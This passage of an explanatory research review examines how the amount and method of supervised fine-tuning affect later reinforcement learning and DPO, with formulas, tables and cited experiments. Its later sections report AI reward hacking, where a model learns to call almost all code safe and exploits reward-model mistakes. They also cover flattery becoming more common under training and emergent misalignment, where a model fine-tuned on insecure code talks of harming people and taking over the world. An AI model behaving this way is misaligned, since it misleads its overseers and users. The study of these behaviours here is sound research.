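The made-up example of two checkpoints answering 100 questions suggests a reason. On the questions it got wrong, the later, more accurate checkpoint gave the correct option a probability of 0.005, compared with 0.3 for the earlier one.

Suppose that reinforcement learning now draws eight samples for each question. On the questions a checkpoint gets wrong, the chance that at least one sample is correct is

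$$1-(1-0.3)^8 = 94\% \qquad\text{or}\qquad 1-(1-0.005)^8 = 4\%$$

for the earlier and later checkpoints respectively. The earlier checkpoint can learn from nearly all its mistakes, while the later one will usually see eight wrong answers and learn nothing. Because cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes so heavily, it is sensitive to just the kind that reinforcement learning has trouble correcting.

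This explanation fits the results, but Kang and colleagues did not test it by changing the models' confidence and nothing else.

### Different datasets and different base models

In a second set of experiments, Kang and colleagues kept the SFT procedure the same and changed the data. They trained some models on the shortest solutions, some on the longest, and others on random samples or mixtures. The researchers did not compare these models by loss, because each validation set came from a different distribution and so could have a different entropy. A shared validation set would remove that difference but favour whichever model was trained on the most similar text.

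Pass@64 largely avoids this problem because a checker marks only the final answer, regardless of how the model words its solution. Its rank correlation with the final results was 0.94 for Llama and 0.98 for Mistral, compared with about 0.70 for accuracy on both. For example, training on the shortest solutions raised Llama's accuracy quickly during SFT, probably because they were close to what it would have written anyway, but the models trained on them ended up well behind after reinforcement learning.

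Qwen3 4B didn't fit the pattern, and Kang and colleagues left it out of the correlations. SFT raised its accuracy a lot, but its accuracy after reinforcement learning mostly stayed the same or got worse. The only clear improvements came from training on the longest solutions or on an equal mix of the longest and shortest.

No proxy can reliably rank outcomes when most of them are nearly the same. The same range restriction affects late pretraining checkpoints. It is less clear why SFT added so little. Qwen3's pretraining data may already have included a lot of similar material, so that SFT mainly changed how the model presented its answers, but the experiments don't test this.

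### When a group of responses gives no signal

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, worked out how much signal GRPO can expect from a prompt. Suppose a model answers it correctly with probability $p$, and GRPO draws a group of $g$ independent responses, each with a reward of 1 or 0. If $S$ responses are correct, the group's mean reward is $\bar r = S/g$. Each correct response has an advantage of $1-\bar r$ and each wrong one has $-\bar r$, so the average squared advantage, which is the variance of the rewards in the group, is

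$$\bar r(1-\bar r)^2 + (1-\bar r)\bar r^2 = \bar r(1-\bar r)$$

Since $S$ follows a binomial distribution, the average of $\bar r$ is $p$ and the average of $\bar r^2$ is $p^2 + p(1-p)/g$. Subtracting one from the other gives the expected variance:

$$p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}$$

For groups of eight, this is 0.219 when $p = 0.5$ but only 0.017 when $p = 0.02$. It is zero when the model always fails or always succeeds.

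The chance that all the rewards in a group are the same, so that the group teaches the model nothing, is

$$(1-p)^g + p^g$$

With eight responses, the chance that all of them fail reaches one half when $p$ falls to 0.083. The change is gradual, but below that point more than half the groups are useless. By symmetry, the same is true of a prompt that the model gets right more than 91.7% of the time. Doubling the group to 16 lowers the 0.083 threshold to 0.042 but requires twice as much sampling.

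For this reason, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, advises developers to pick a task the model already solves sometimes and check that rewards differ within the first groups.

### A coding model that became harder to train

Aphale and Liu trained two coding models on 5,000 programming problems with worked solutions and saved checkpoints after different numbers of epochs. They then ran 400 steps of GRPO from each checkpoint, using groups of eight responses and rewarding a response only if it passed every unit test. They repeated the whole procedure with three random seeds and tested the models on 40 held-out problems.

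The table gives the results for the smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B. The researchers drew 128 samples per problem before and after training, and 20 per problem every 50 steps during training.

| SFT epochs | Entropy before | Pass@1 before | Pass@10 before | Peak pass@10 during GRPO | Pass@10 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.663 | 0.806 | 0.597 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.660 | 0.750 | 0.643 |
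| 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.655 | 0.671 | 0.594 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.675 | 0.608 | 0.566 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.700 | 0.481 | 0.553 |

The checkpoint with the highest pass@1 was the worst starting point for reinforcement learning. In one seed, its pass@1 dropped to 0.020 by step 200, while the model with one epoch of SFT stayed between 0.276 and 0.335.

The difference between the best and worst starts is 0.325 in the second-to-last column but only 0.090 in the last. For the 5.8-epoch start, the score after training is higher than the best one recorded during it, which shouldn't happen if both tests measure the same thing. That start comes last in both columns, so the direction of the effect is fairly convincing, but its size is not. On the final test, reinforcement learning lowered pass@10 from every start.

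The larger model, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, showed no such inversion. Its peak pass@10 was between 0.861 and 0.891 for all four checkpoints. Its pass@1 before GRPO was at least 0.351, more than four times the threshold of 0.083, which is consistent with the theory. But the two models also differ in size, family and pretraining, and any of these could explain the different results.

### Does vanishing reward variance explain the failure?

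Aphale and Liu argue that long SFT lowers entropy, so the model writes nearly identical responses. The rewards in each group then become identical too, the training signal vanishes, and the model can't recover. The lack of reward variance is a good explanation for why the model can't recover, since at a pass@1 of 0.020 about 85% of groups would have identical rewards, but it doesn't explain how the model reached such a low pass@1.

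Before GRPO began, the formula favoured the wrong checkpoint. The expected variance was 0.133 after 5.8 epochs of SFT and 0.112 after one, because variance increases with $p$ when $p$ is below one half. The 5.8-epoch checkpoint also had the highest pass@10, the chance of at least one correct answer in ten tries. A group with identical rewards produces no update, which can stop a model from improving but can't by itself make it worse. Aphale and Liu suggest that leftover momentum in the optimiser and weight decay made the model worse, but they did not test this, and the drop seems too large for that to explain.

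The threshold is also approximate, because the formula applies to a single prompt and pass@1 is an average over many. If the 5.8-epoch model had solved every problem with a probability of 0.187, it would have solved 87% of them within ten tries. It actually solved 70%, so some problems must have been much harder than others, and more groups would have failed completely than if every problem were equally hard.

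Another experiment is evidence against vanishing gradients. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter EvoLM model on maths for either 2 or 32 epochs. The longer training cut entropy from 0.184 to 0.024 and raised accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark only from 15.2% to 15.8%. The 32-epoch model then gained much less from reinforcement learning than the 2-epoch model. Its gradients during reinforcement learning were larger, but its weights moved less. This could happen if the gradients pointed in different directions from step to step and largely cancelled out, but that is only a guess.

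Liu and colleagues call the problem a loss of plasticity, meaning that the model has become harder to change. They partly reversed it by averaging the over-trained model's weights with the base model's and resetting the neurons that contributed most to overconfidence. A developer who has trained for too long may not have to start again.

Raising a checkpoint's entropy does not by itself make it a better start for reinforcement learning. Aphale and Liu used label smoothing, which trains a model to leave a little probability for every token in its vocabulary, on the 5.8-epoch checkpoint. In the one seed they tried, its pass@1 before GRPO rose to 0.600, the highest of any model in the study, but its peak pass@10 during GRPO was only 0.214, the lowest. Higher entropy helps only if some of the probability goes to other plausible solutions, and label smoothing also spreads it over useless tokens.

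### Why pass@64 was less useful for the coding model

Pass@64 ranked Kang and colleagues' checkpoints almost perfectly, but it ranged only from 0.897 to 0.932 across the coding checkpoints, a difference of between one and two problems out of 40. Its rank correlation with peak pass@10 was still positive, at 0.57, compared with 0.69 for entropy and −0.75 for pass@1.

The two results are compatible. The maths benchmarks included hard competition problems, and Kang and colleagues varied the amount or type of SFT data as well as the number of epochs, so pass@64 could vary more. In the coding experiment, all five checkpoints could solve about nine in ten problems within 64 tries. Pass@64 can't separate checkpoints that all score near its ceiling, so a developer using it needs problems that are hard enough. Lowering $k$ is not a safe alternative, because pass@10 before GRPO had a correlation of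 −0.54 with the outcome.

In practice, coverage seems to be necessary for reinforcement learning but not sufficient.

The coding results are weaker evidence for entropy than the correlation of 0.69 suggests. The checkpoints differed only in the number of SFT epochs, and peak pass@10 fell each time that number increased. Any measure that changed steadily with training would have correlated with the outcome, and the number of epochs would have ranked the average results perfectly. Aphale and Liu also measured entropy at only one point, just before the model began its response. They don't report validation loss, so we can't tell from their experiment whether loss would have done better.

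They suggest flagging checkpoints with an entropy below 0.18, but they chose that number after seeing the results for the same model. In the seed they used to set it, the rule flags the checkpoint with 1.9 epochs of SFT, which had the best average score after GRPO, and passes the one with 3.8 epochs, which did worse. A new model would need its own cutoff, and setting one requires the same runs that the cutoff is meant to avoid.

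Entropy measured ten steps into GRPO was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.82. A short trial run may therefore be more informative than any measurement of the starting checkpoint. But Kang and colleagues warn that the model that improves fastest at first may not end up best, so trial runs are probably better for detecting failures than for choosing the best checkpoint.

### Starting too early

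Too little SFT can also make reinforcement learning fail. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to run Python code while solving maths problems. They fine-tuned it on a larger model's solutions and then started reinforcement learning from the checkpoints after epochs 1, 8 and 16. The run from epoch 8 succeeded, but the other two collapsed.

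After one epoch of SFT, the model called Python often but wrote repetitive or aimless code. Its accuracy had dropped, and many of its responses hit the length limit. Reinforcement learning made these habits worse. By epoch 8, the model was using the results of its code in its reasoning, and both pass@1 and pass@8 had improved.

The failure from epoch 16 would have been hard to predict from accuracy, since that checkpoint had a higher pass@1 than the one from epoch 8. Developers usually generate responses with one program and calculate updates with another, and the two give slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Cheng and colleagues found a warning sign in this mismatch, which was about five times larger for the epoch-16 model.

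This matters because the updates depend on ratios of probabilities. If one program gives a token 0.500 and the other gives it 0.501, the ratio is almost exactly 1. If they give it 0.0001 and 0.0011, the absolute difference is the same, but the ratio is 11. Cheng and colleagues think the over-trained model was more likely to produce such improbable tokens, partly because the code's output was not text the model would have written itself. The same effect could also have lowered the over-trained coding model's accuracy, although Aphale and Liu did not measure this effect.

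Collapse depended on the reinforcement learning settings as well as the starting checkpoint. In another comparison, training collapsed when the researchers made four updates from each batch of responses, and making only one update per batch fixed it. So a checkpoint that fails under one set of settings might succeed under another.

Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the checkpoint by pass@k and response length instead of training loss. They don't report held-out loss, so we can't tell from their results whether choosing by held-out loss would have led to epoch 8.

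The best number of SFT epochs doesn't carry over from one project to another. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), a study of agents that navigate screens, started separate reinforcement learning runs from the checkpoints after each of five SFT epochs. The run from the epoch-1 checkpoint had a lower reward at first but finished with the highest. How much a model learns in an epoch depends on the number of examples, the learning rate and the difficulty of the skill, so advice such as "stop after two epochs" means little without those details.

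SFT can also make a model's attempts more varied. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) compares reinforcement learning from a base model and from a fine-tuned one on 270 real software issues. Pass@1 rose by 4.0 points from the base model and 7.8 from the fine-tuned one, a difference of only about ten issues. The paper attributes the larger gain to the fine-tuned model trying a wider range of edits, so that its groups more often contained both working and failing ones.

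### A case where loss gave the right warning

In *SignalReasoner*, Sun (2026) fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 3,542 worked solutions, about half of them on wireless communication. Validation loss fell from 1.01 to about 0.684, then rose gradually to about 0.71 by the end of the single epoch. Reinforcement learning from the final checkpoint gave noticeably lower accuracy than from an earlier one, so Sun used the earlier one for the rest of the study.

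This agrees with Kang and colleagues' results, and a developer who stopped training when the loss stopped falling would probably have chosen a good checkpoint. But the evidence is weak, because Sun gives no scores for the comparison and doesn't say whether the chosen checkpoint had the lowest loss. The suggested cause, lower entropy, is plausible but wasn't measured.

How much SFT helped in this study also depended on the reinforcement learning algorithm. With GRPO, final accuracy was 34.5% without SFT and 34.4% with it. With GMPO, a GRPO variant that limits how much individual tokens influence each update, it was 34.6% without SFT and 39.1% with it. Each figure comes from one run on 800 questions, so the larger gap could be partly luck. But if the effect is real, the best checkpoint may depend on the algorithm.

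### SFT designed for the next stage

A developer can also change SFT itself. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, trained 19 models on logic puzzles using different versions of the SFT loss, then gave them all the same GRPO training. The models' rankings before and after GRPO differed considerably. For Qwen3 1.7B, the version that learned only from tokens already fairly probable under the model did best before GRPO and worst afterwards. Rankings by pass@k with a large $k$ were not always preserved either.

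Their explanation is that the model learns from another model's responses in SFT, but only from its own in reinforcement learning. The other model's responses include steps that the trained model would hardly ever continue in the same way. Training it to imitate those steps is mostly wasted, and may lead it into dead ends.

Their method, PEAR, gives each token in the SFT data a weight that depends on the rest of the response. If $q$ is the model's probability for a token and $p$ is the original writer's, the weight for token $t$ is

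$$G_t = \gamma^{T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{q(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{p(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}$$

where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Suppose the writer follows a token with two others that it gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, while the model gives them 0.1 and 0.2. Ignoring $\gamma$, the weight is 0.02/0.72, or about 0.03, so the model learns very little from the first token. In practice, Zhang and colleagues limit each ratio to between about 0.92 and 1.35, so only a long run of implausible tokens brings the weight that low.

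After the same GRPO training, models prepared with PEAR scored 4 to 6 points higher on maths than those prepared with ordinary SFT in three cases, and 25 points higher in a fourth. The fourth model had learned to reason from a different family of models, and the researchers expect PEAR to help most when the model differs a lot from the writer of the SFT data. Weighting each token by its own ratio alone gave results from one point better to six points worse than ordinary SFT, so the benefit seems to come from taking the rest of the response into account.

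Before GRPO, PEAR models did not always beat ordinary ones, so a developer who compared them at that stage might have rejected the better starting point. Choosing by held-out loss would probably have led to the same mistake, because PEAR is designed to learn less from parts of the reference responses, which should raise the ordinary loss on similar text. Kang and colleagues' result therefore applies to checkpoints trained with the same loss function, and extending it to comparisons between different loss functions would be risky.

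### Behaviour other than correct answers

Nearly all these experiments measure correct answers, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) provides some evidence on alignment quality. It reports that the SFT checkpoint helps predict alignment-relevant behaviour in the final model, but that reinforcement learning can make a behaviour much more or less common.

Combining two measurements at the SFT checkpoint gave better predictions. The first is how common a behaviour is, and the second is its selective advantage, or how strongly the reward favours responses that show it. Behaviours with a positive advantage become more common, those with a negative advantage become rarer, and those with an advantage near zero stay about as common as they were after SFT. A few dozen groups of scored responses are enough to estimate both measurements.

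The same approach predicts how much the reward itself will rise. In the developers' equation, the reward $R$ increases at a rate of

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \kappa\eta\,\sigma_R$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the rewards within a group and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant that they fitted on one completed run. Across 318 runs, the predicted gains had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual ones, better than predictions from pass@k alone.

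In the coding experiment, the start with the most reward variance did worst, which seems to conflict with this. But the expected variance there ranged only from 0.112 to 0.133, too little to affect the outcome much. The Beam developers compared rewards for many different principles, and the spread of those rewards probably varied much more.

Their result also shows a limit of choosing a starting checkpoint by loss or pass@64. Suppose that 1% of a model's responses after SFT flatter the user, and that the reward slightly favours flattery. Flattery could become more common during reinforcement learning even if the checkpoint had the lowest loss and the highest pass@64. Detecting that risk requires sampling the checkpoint's responses and scoring them with the reward that reinforcement learning will use.

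## Does a lower SFT loss help preference optimisation?

A lower SFT loss doesn't reliably lead to a better model after preference optimisation. In two studies of open-ended chat, models with less SFT, or a gentler form of it, did better after DPO. In a study of finding security flaws in code, more SFT helped. All three studies compare amounts or methods of SFT rather than held-out loss. Extra epochs can lower or raise that loss, so the evidence about it is indirect.

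### What the SFT model does in the next stage

The SFT model is usually both the starting point for preference optimisation and the frozen reference that the DPO loss or KL penalty uses to limit drift. It also often generates the responses that people or a judge model compare. Developers may build the reward model from it too, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) did in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Choosing a different SFT checkpoint can therefore change the training data and the objective as well as the starting weights.

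To show what the reference does, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, rearranged the DPO loss as

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi(y_r \mid x)} + c\right]\right), \qquad c = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}$$

The constant $c$ is positive if the reference gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. They proved that the trained model ranks the pair correctly only once its loss on that pair has fallen to $-\ln\sigma(\beta c)$. If a share $a$ of raters prefer the chosen response and the data record that share, perfect training would end at

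$$\ln\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi(y_r \mid x)} = -c + \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

The table applies these formulas to two made-up reference models that both rank a pair wrongly, with $\beta = 0.1$ and 80% of raters preferring the chosen response.

| | Mild reference | Sharply peaked reference |
|---|---|---|
| $c$ | 2 | 20 |
| Loss at the start | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Loss needed to correct the ranking | 0.598 | 0.127 |
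| Final log-ratio after perfect training | 11.9 | −6.1 |

With the peaked reference, the rejected response would still be about 460 times as probable as the chosen one after perfect training. A $c$ of 20 is plausible, since a difference of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 20 over 200 tokens. At the first step, DPO gives every pair the same weight, even those the reference ranks worst.

Most preference datasets record only one choice per pair, which amounts to setting $a = 1$. Perfect training would then correct every ranking, but real training stops long before that. Chen and colleagues also tried more SFT on the chosen responses with several models, but ranking accuracy hardly improved, probably because SFT data doesn't indicate which responses are worse.

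### The squeezing effect

DPO can make the chosen response less likely, even though raising its probability lowers the loss. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, attribute this to the "squeezing effect". When training lowers the probability of a response that was already unlikely, most of the freed probability goes to whatever was already most likely, and other good responses can become less likely.

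The cause is the softmax, the function that turns a model's logits into probabilities that sum to one. In a simple classifier, one step that pushes down token $r$ changes each logit $z_i$ by

$$z_i \leftarrow z_i + \eta\,(p_i - \mathbb{1}[i=r])$$

where $p_i$ is the token's current probability, $\eta$ is the step size and the last term is 1 for the rejected token and 0 for the others. The logit of every other token rises in proportion to its probability, so the favourite gains most. The table shows one step with $\eta = 1$ for two made-up models.

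| Token | Flatter model, before | After | Peaked model, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 40% | 46.4% | 90% | 95.7% |
| Good alternative | 30% | 31.5% | 6% | 2.8% |
| Another alternative | 20% | 19.0% | 3% | 1.3% |
| Rejected | 10% | 3.2% | 1% | 0.2% |

In the peaked model, the rejected token started with a probability below 1%, but both alternatives lost more than half their probability. If the chosen response uses one of those alternatives, it becomes less likely too.

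DPO also pushes the chosen response up. Where the chosen and rejected responses share preceding text, this upward push and the downward push on the rejected response cancel the squeezing, so the only effect is to raise the chosen token's logit and lower the rejected token's. After the responses diverge, their tokens follow different text, so the cancellation is incomplete.

Ren and Sutherland tracked the probabilities of many kinds of response in models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In one model, eight epochs of DPO raised the average log-probability of the model's most likely tokens from −113 to −63, while the other responses they tracked became less likely. When they ran DPO after zero, one and ten epochs of SFT, probabilities fell fastest after ten, as the theory predicts for a more peaked model. They did not measure answer quality in this comparison.

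They did measure quality when they tested a remedy, which was to include the rejected responses in SFT so that the model would give them a higher probability when DPO began. Before DPO, the resulting model won only 47% of comparisons with an ordinary SFT model. After four epochs of DPO on both models, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. The two models had given the chosen responses similar probabilities during SFT, so their imitation loss on those responses would have differed little.

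*Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (Feng, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives a different account of why chosen responses become less probable. It points out that the DPO loss is more sensitive to the rejected response's probability than to the chosen one's, when each is divided by its probability under the reference model. But this difference depends on the scale. The two sensitivities are always equal when measured in log-probabilities, so the formula alone doesn't explain the drop.

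*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that also take images as input, attributes the problem to rejected responses that are too easy to tell apart from the preferred ones, because they can keep producing large gradients even when their loss is small. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* links squeezing to directions of high curvature and proposes a version of SAM as a remedy. Both papers, like Ren and Sutherland, trace the problem to pushing down the rejected response.

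### Chat models that did better with less SFT

Zephyr, an early open chat model, did best with one epoch of SFT followed by three of DPO. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5, then ran DPO on a fixed set of response pairs written by other models and rated by GPT-4. After more than one epoch of SFT, longer DPO made the model worse.

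Skipping SFT was much worse still. The table shows MT-Bench scores, which GPT-4 gives out of ten, and the share of AlpacaEval comparisons won against an older OpenAI model.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| One epoch of DPO, no SFT | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| One epoch of SFT | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| One epoch of SFT, then one more on the top-rated responses | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| One epoch of SFT, then one of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

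The model without SFT had not learned the conversation format and kept writing extra turns. So SFT was necessary, but one epoch was enough. Tunstall and colleagues give no margins of error for MT-Bench, so their comparison of epochs is stronger evidence that more SFT was unnecessary than that it was harmful.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, changed the SFT method instead. Their loss ignores a token once its probability has risen by more than a set fraction since the trainer last saved a comparison copy of the model. With a typical limit of 28%, a token with a starting probability of 0.10 stops receiving updates at 0.128 until the next copy. This prevented the drop in entropy they saw at the end of each epoch of ordinary SFT.

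They trained Qwen3 4B on the chosen responses from UltraFeedback and then ran DPO. UltraFeedback is the same collection of rated responses that Zephyr used for DPO. The table gives win rates on two chat benchmarks, with the AlpacaEval figures adjusted for response length.

| SFT method | AlpacaEval before DPO | After DPO | Arena-Hard before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.2% | 17.0% | 17.9% | 26.5% |
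| Proximal, twice as many steps | 12.0% | 19.3% | 17.4% | 30.2% |
| Proximal | 11.8% | 23.3% | 11.4% | 36.4% |

DPO exactly reversed the models' order on both benchmarks, so a developer who picked the best chat model before DPO would have ended up with the worst one afterwards. As with PEAR, choosing by held-out loss might have led to the same mistake. Doubling the proximal training also hurt the final result, which is consistent with the Zephyr findings. Zhu and colleagues suggest that after ordinary SFT the model rarely produces anything like the rejected responses, so it learns little from DPO. This explanation fits the squeezing effect, but their method does more than raise entropy.

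### A coding task where more SFT helped

Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, trained Qwen3 4B to find vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. Each test item pairs flawed code with its patched version. To get credit, the model has to find the flaw in the original and recognise that the patched version no longer has it. A judge model also checks its explanation of the cause.

Starting DPO after five epochs of SFT instead of one raised the final score by 34.9%. The gain was 14.5% for ORPO, which combines the SFT loss with a preference term and needs no reference model. These are relative gains on low scores. In the final comparison, the SFT model scored 15.0%, the DPO model 16.9% and the ORPO model 15.1%. The SFT model also improved with each extra epoch, and that improvement may account for much of the gain in the DPO and ORPO scores.

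The same five-epoch checkpoint was a worse start for GRPO than the three-epoch one, by 9.1%. Since it was the better start for DPO, no single score, including held-out loss, could have ranked the two checkpoints correctly for both methods.

A much smaller experiment gives weak evidence in the same direction. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained GPT-2 to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. DPO reached 90.05% accuracy after nine epochs of SFT and 89.77% after three. They ran each setting once, so the difference may be luck. The DPO loss they write down also leaves out the reference model. And with only two possible labels, any probability taken from the wrong one goes to the right one, so squeezing can't cause its usual harm.

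### Why the results might differ

The kind of task is one possible explanation. Finding vulnerabilities is hard, and the model was still learning to do it, since it scored 7.5% before SFT and 15.0% afterwards. Tunstall and colleagues were mainly teaching a capable base model to hold a conversation, and one pass through 200,000 dialogues may have been enough. The tests differ too. A judge comparing chat responses can reward variety and style, while Li and colleagues' judge checks for one specific cause.

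The source of the response pairs may matter just as much. Li and colleagues sampled eight responses per question from the SFT model and paired good ones with bad ones. The model was therefore fairly likely to write the rejected responses, and Ren and Sutherland's theory predicts less squeezing in that case. In the two chat studies, other models wrote the pairs, and more SFT could make the rejected responses even less likely. If each of Li and colleagues' checkpoints supplied its own pairs, the later ones may also have trained on better data.

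They also divided each log-ratio in the DPO loss by the length of the response. Suppose two responses are each 500 tokens long, and the preferred one's log-ratio is 50 nats higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, the standard loss would treat the pair as nearly solved and give it less than 1% of the maximum weight. The length-adjusted loss would give it about half the maximum, roughly the same as at the start of training. So the result may not carry over to ordinary DPO.

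The source of the preference pairs is the most convincing of these explanations because it has a worked-out mechanism, but the studies differ in too many other ways to isolate its effect. A direct test would be to take several checkpoints from one SFT run and train two copies of each with DPO, one on pairs of its own responses and the other on a fixed set of pairs from other models. Repeating this for chat and for a task with checkable answers would show how much the task matters.

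### Held-out scores during preference optimisation

Held-out scores from the preference stage can also mislead. One is ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Chen and colleagues found that the released Zephyr model ranked only 42% of pairs correctly on one validation set, or 54% after adjusting for length, although people had found it a good chat model for its size. Llama 2 7B Chat scored 40% and 53%. The unadjusted figures are low partly because chosen responses tend to be longer, and every extra token lowers a response's probability.

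The DPO loss can fall a long way without correcting many rankings. In a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on Anthropic-HH, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the reference model's wrong rankings by the time validation loss reached its lowest point. Most of the improvement came from widening the gap between the two responses in pairs that were already ranked correctly.

Chen and colleagues also compared ranking accuracy with win rate, the share of the model's own responses that GPT-4 preferred to a baseline's. Early in training, the two rose together. As the weights moved further from the reference, ranking accuracy and the loss on test pairs kept improving, but the win rate fell. Zephyr, by contrast, kept getting better at chat despite an obvious sign of overfitting. After one epoch of DPO, it ranked its training pairs almost perfectly relative to the reference, yet two more epochs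 improved its chat scores. A developer therefore can't safely decide when to stop DPO from held-out loss alone.

### Accurate reward models can teach slowly

When developers use a separate reward model, they usually judge it by its accuracy on held-out pairs. Razin and colleagues argue that this misses how far apart its scores are. A reward model could rank every response correctly but score them all between 0.50 and 0.51, which would give reinforcement learning very little to work with. They proved that the time needed for a given improvement has a lower bound proportional to

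$$\left(\text{average reward variance}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where the variance is over the starting model's own responses to each prompt. Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the bound.

To test this, they used a strong existing reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained five weaker ones on its preferences. A sixth kept the stand-in's rankings but compressed its scores into a narrower range. The table shows three of the six, all normalised to the same scale.

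| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the SFT model's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the SFT model's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect rankings, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved the 2.8-billion-parameter language model more slowly than less accurate ones did. Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. The average of variance and overall accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with the gain. The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful in general, because there were only six reward models and the researchers built one specifically to separate accuracy from variance.

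Variance also depends on the SFT model. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed between language models. A developer therefore can't expect to find the best combination by choosing the SFT checkpoint and the reward model separately, each by its held-out score.

### Over-optimisation

A reward model that picks SFT checkpoints well can still be a poor measure of progress once training optimises against it. The InstructGPT developers used one to compare checkpoints that had only learned to imitate demonstrations, so none had been trained to exploit the reward model's mistakes. But reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring responses, including ones that score well only because the reward model is wrong.

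Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model as the true standard, trained smaller ones to copy it, and optimised language models against the copies. The copies' scores kept rising, but the true score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the true gain with

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})}$$

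where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. With made-up values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the true score peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 nats and is back to where it started at about 148.

Newer results also suggest that high reward variance speeds up learning, but that the language model may learn the wrong thing if the reward model is inaccurate. Of the public reward models Razin and colleagues tested, the least accurate on a standard benchmark had the highest variance for every starting model. Training with it produced the largest gains in its own score, but not in the true reward. In longer runs, the true reward levelled off sooner when training used an imperfect reward model than when it used the true reward, and sometimes fell.

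Hand-written rewards can fail in the same way. When Li and colleagues rewarded their model for naming the right type of vulnerability, it learned to call almost all code safe, because that was easier to get right. Rewards based on a judge's assessment of its reasoning worked better. To check that the model had not just overfit to that judge, they rescored its answers with a different judge, and it scored 20.9% instead of 21.1%.

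## Can two checkpoints with similar loss differ in safety?

Two checkpoints with similar loss can differ a lot in safety. The loss is an average over mostly ordinary text, so a change in how a model handles a few dangerous requests hardly affects it. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also make a model behave harmfully on subjects that the held-out text doesn't cover. It is less clear how often this matters to a developer choosing between checkpoints, because most experiments used deliberately harmful training data or compared only a few checkpoints.

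### Rare behaviour in an average

Suppose a held-out set contains 10,000 responses of 200 tokens each, and one of them is a refusal to help with a dangerous request. Checkpoint A gives the first token of that refusal a probability of 0.99, and checkpoint B gives it 0.5. On every other token they are identical. B's average loss is then higher by

$$\frac{\ln 0.99 - \ln 0.5}{10{,}000 \times 200} \approx 0.00000034$$

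Even the 0.004 gap in loss between two of Yano and colleagues' models was about 12,000 times as large as the gap between A and B. If B gave the refusal a probability of 0.001, so that it almost always complied, its loss would still be only 0.0000035 higher than A's.

A held-out set made up entirely of refusals would help only a little, because the decision to refuse takes one token out of 200 and the rest of a refusal is easy to predict once it has begun. The losses of A and B would differ by 0.0034 per token, and a checkpoint's slight preference for different wording could easily outweigh that.

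Sampling responses avoids this dilution, but a small sample can still miss rare behaviour. If one response in 100,000 is harmful, a test of 1,000 responses has a 99% chance of finding none, while a billion responses to users would include about 10,000 harmful ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability that each test prompt would produce a harmful behaviour. The highest probability they found rose predictably with the number of prompts, so they could forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists several newer methods, some for rare prompts and others for rare responses to a given prompt.

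### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour on many subjects that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow one. Betley and colleagues (2025) coined the term after training GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model began to talk about harming people and taking over the world when asked unrelated questions, although the code examples contained no such views.

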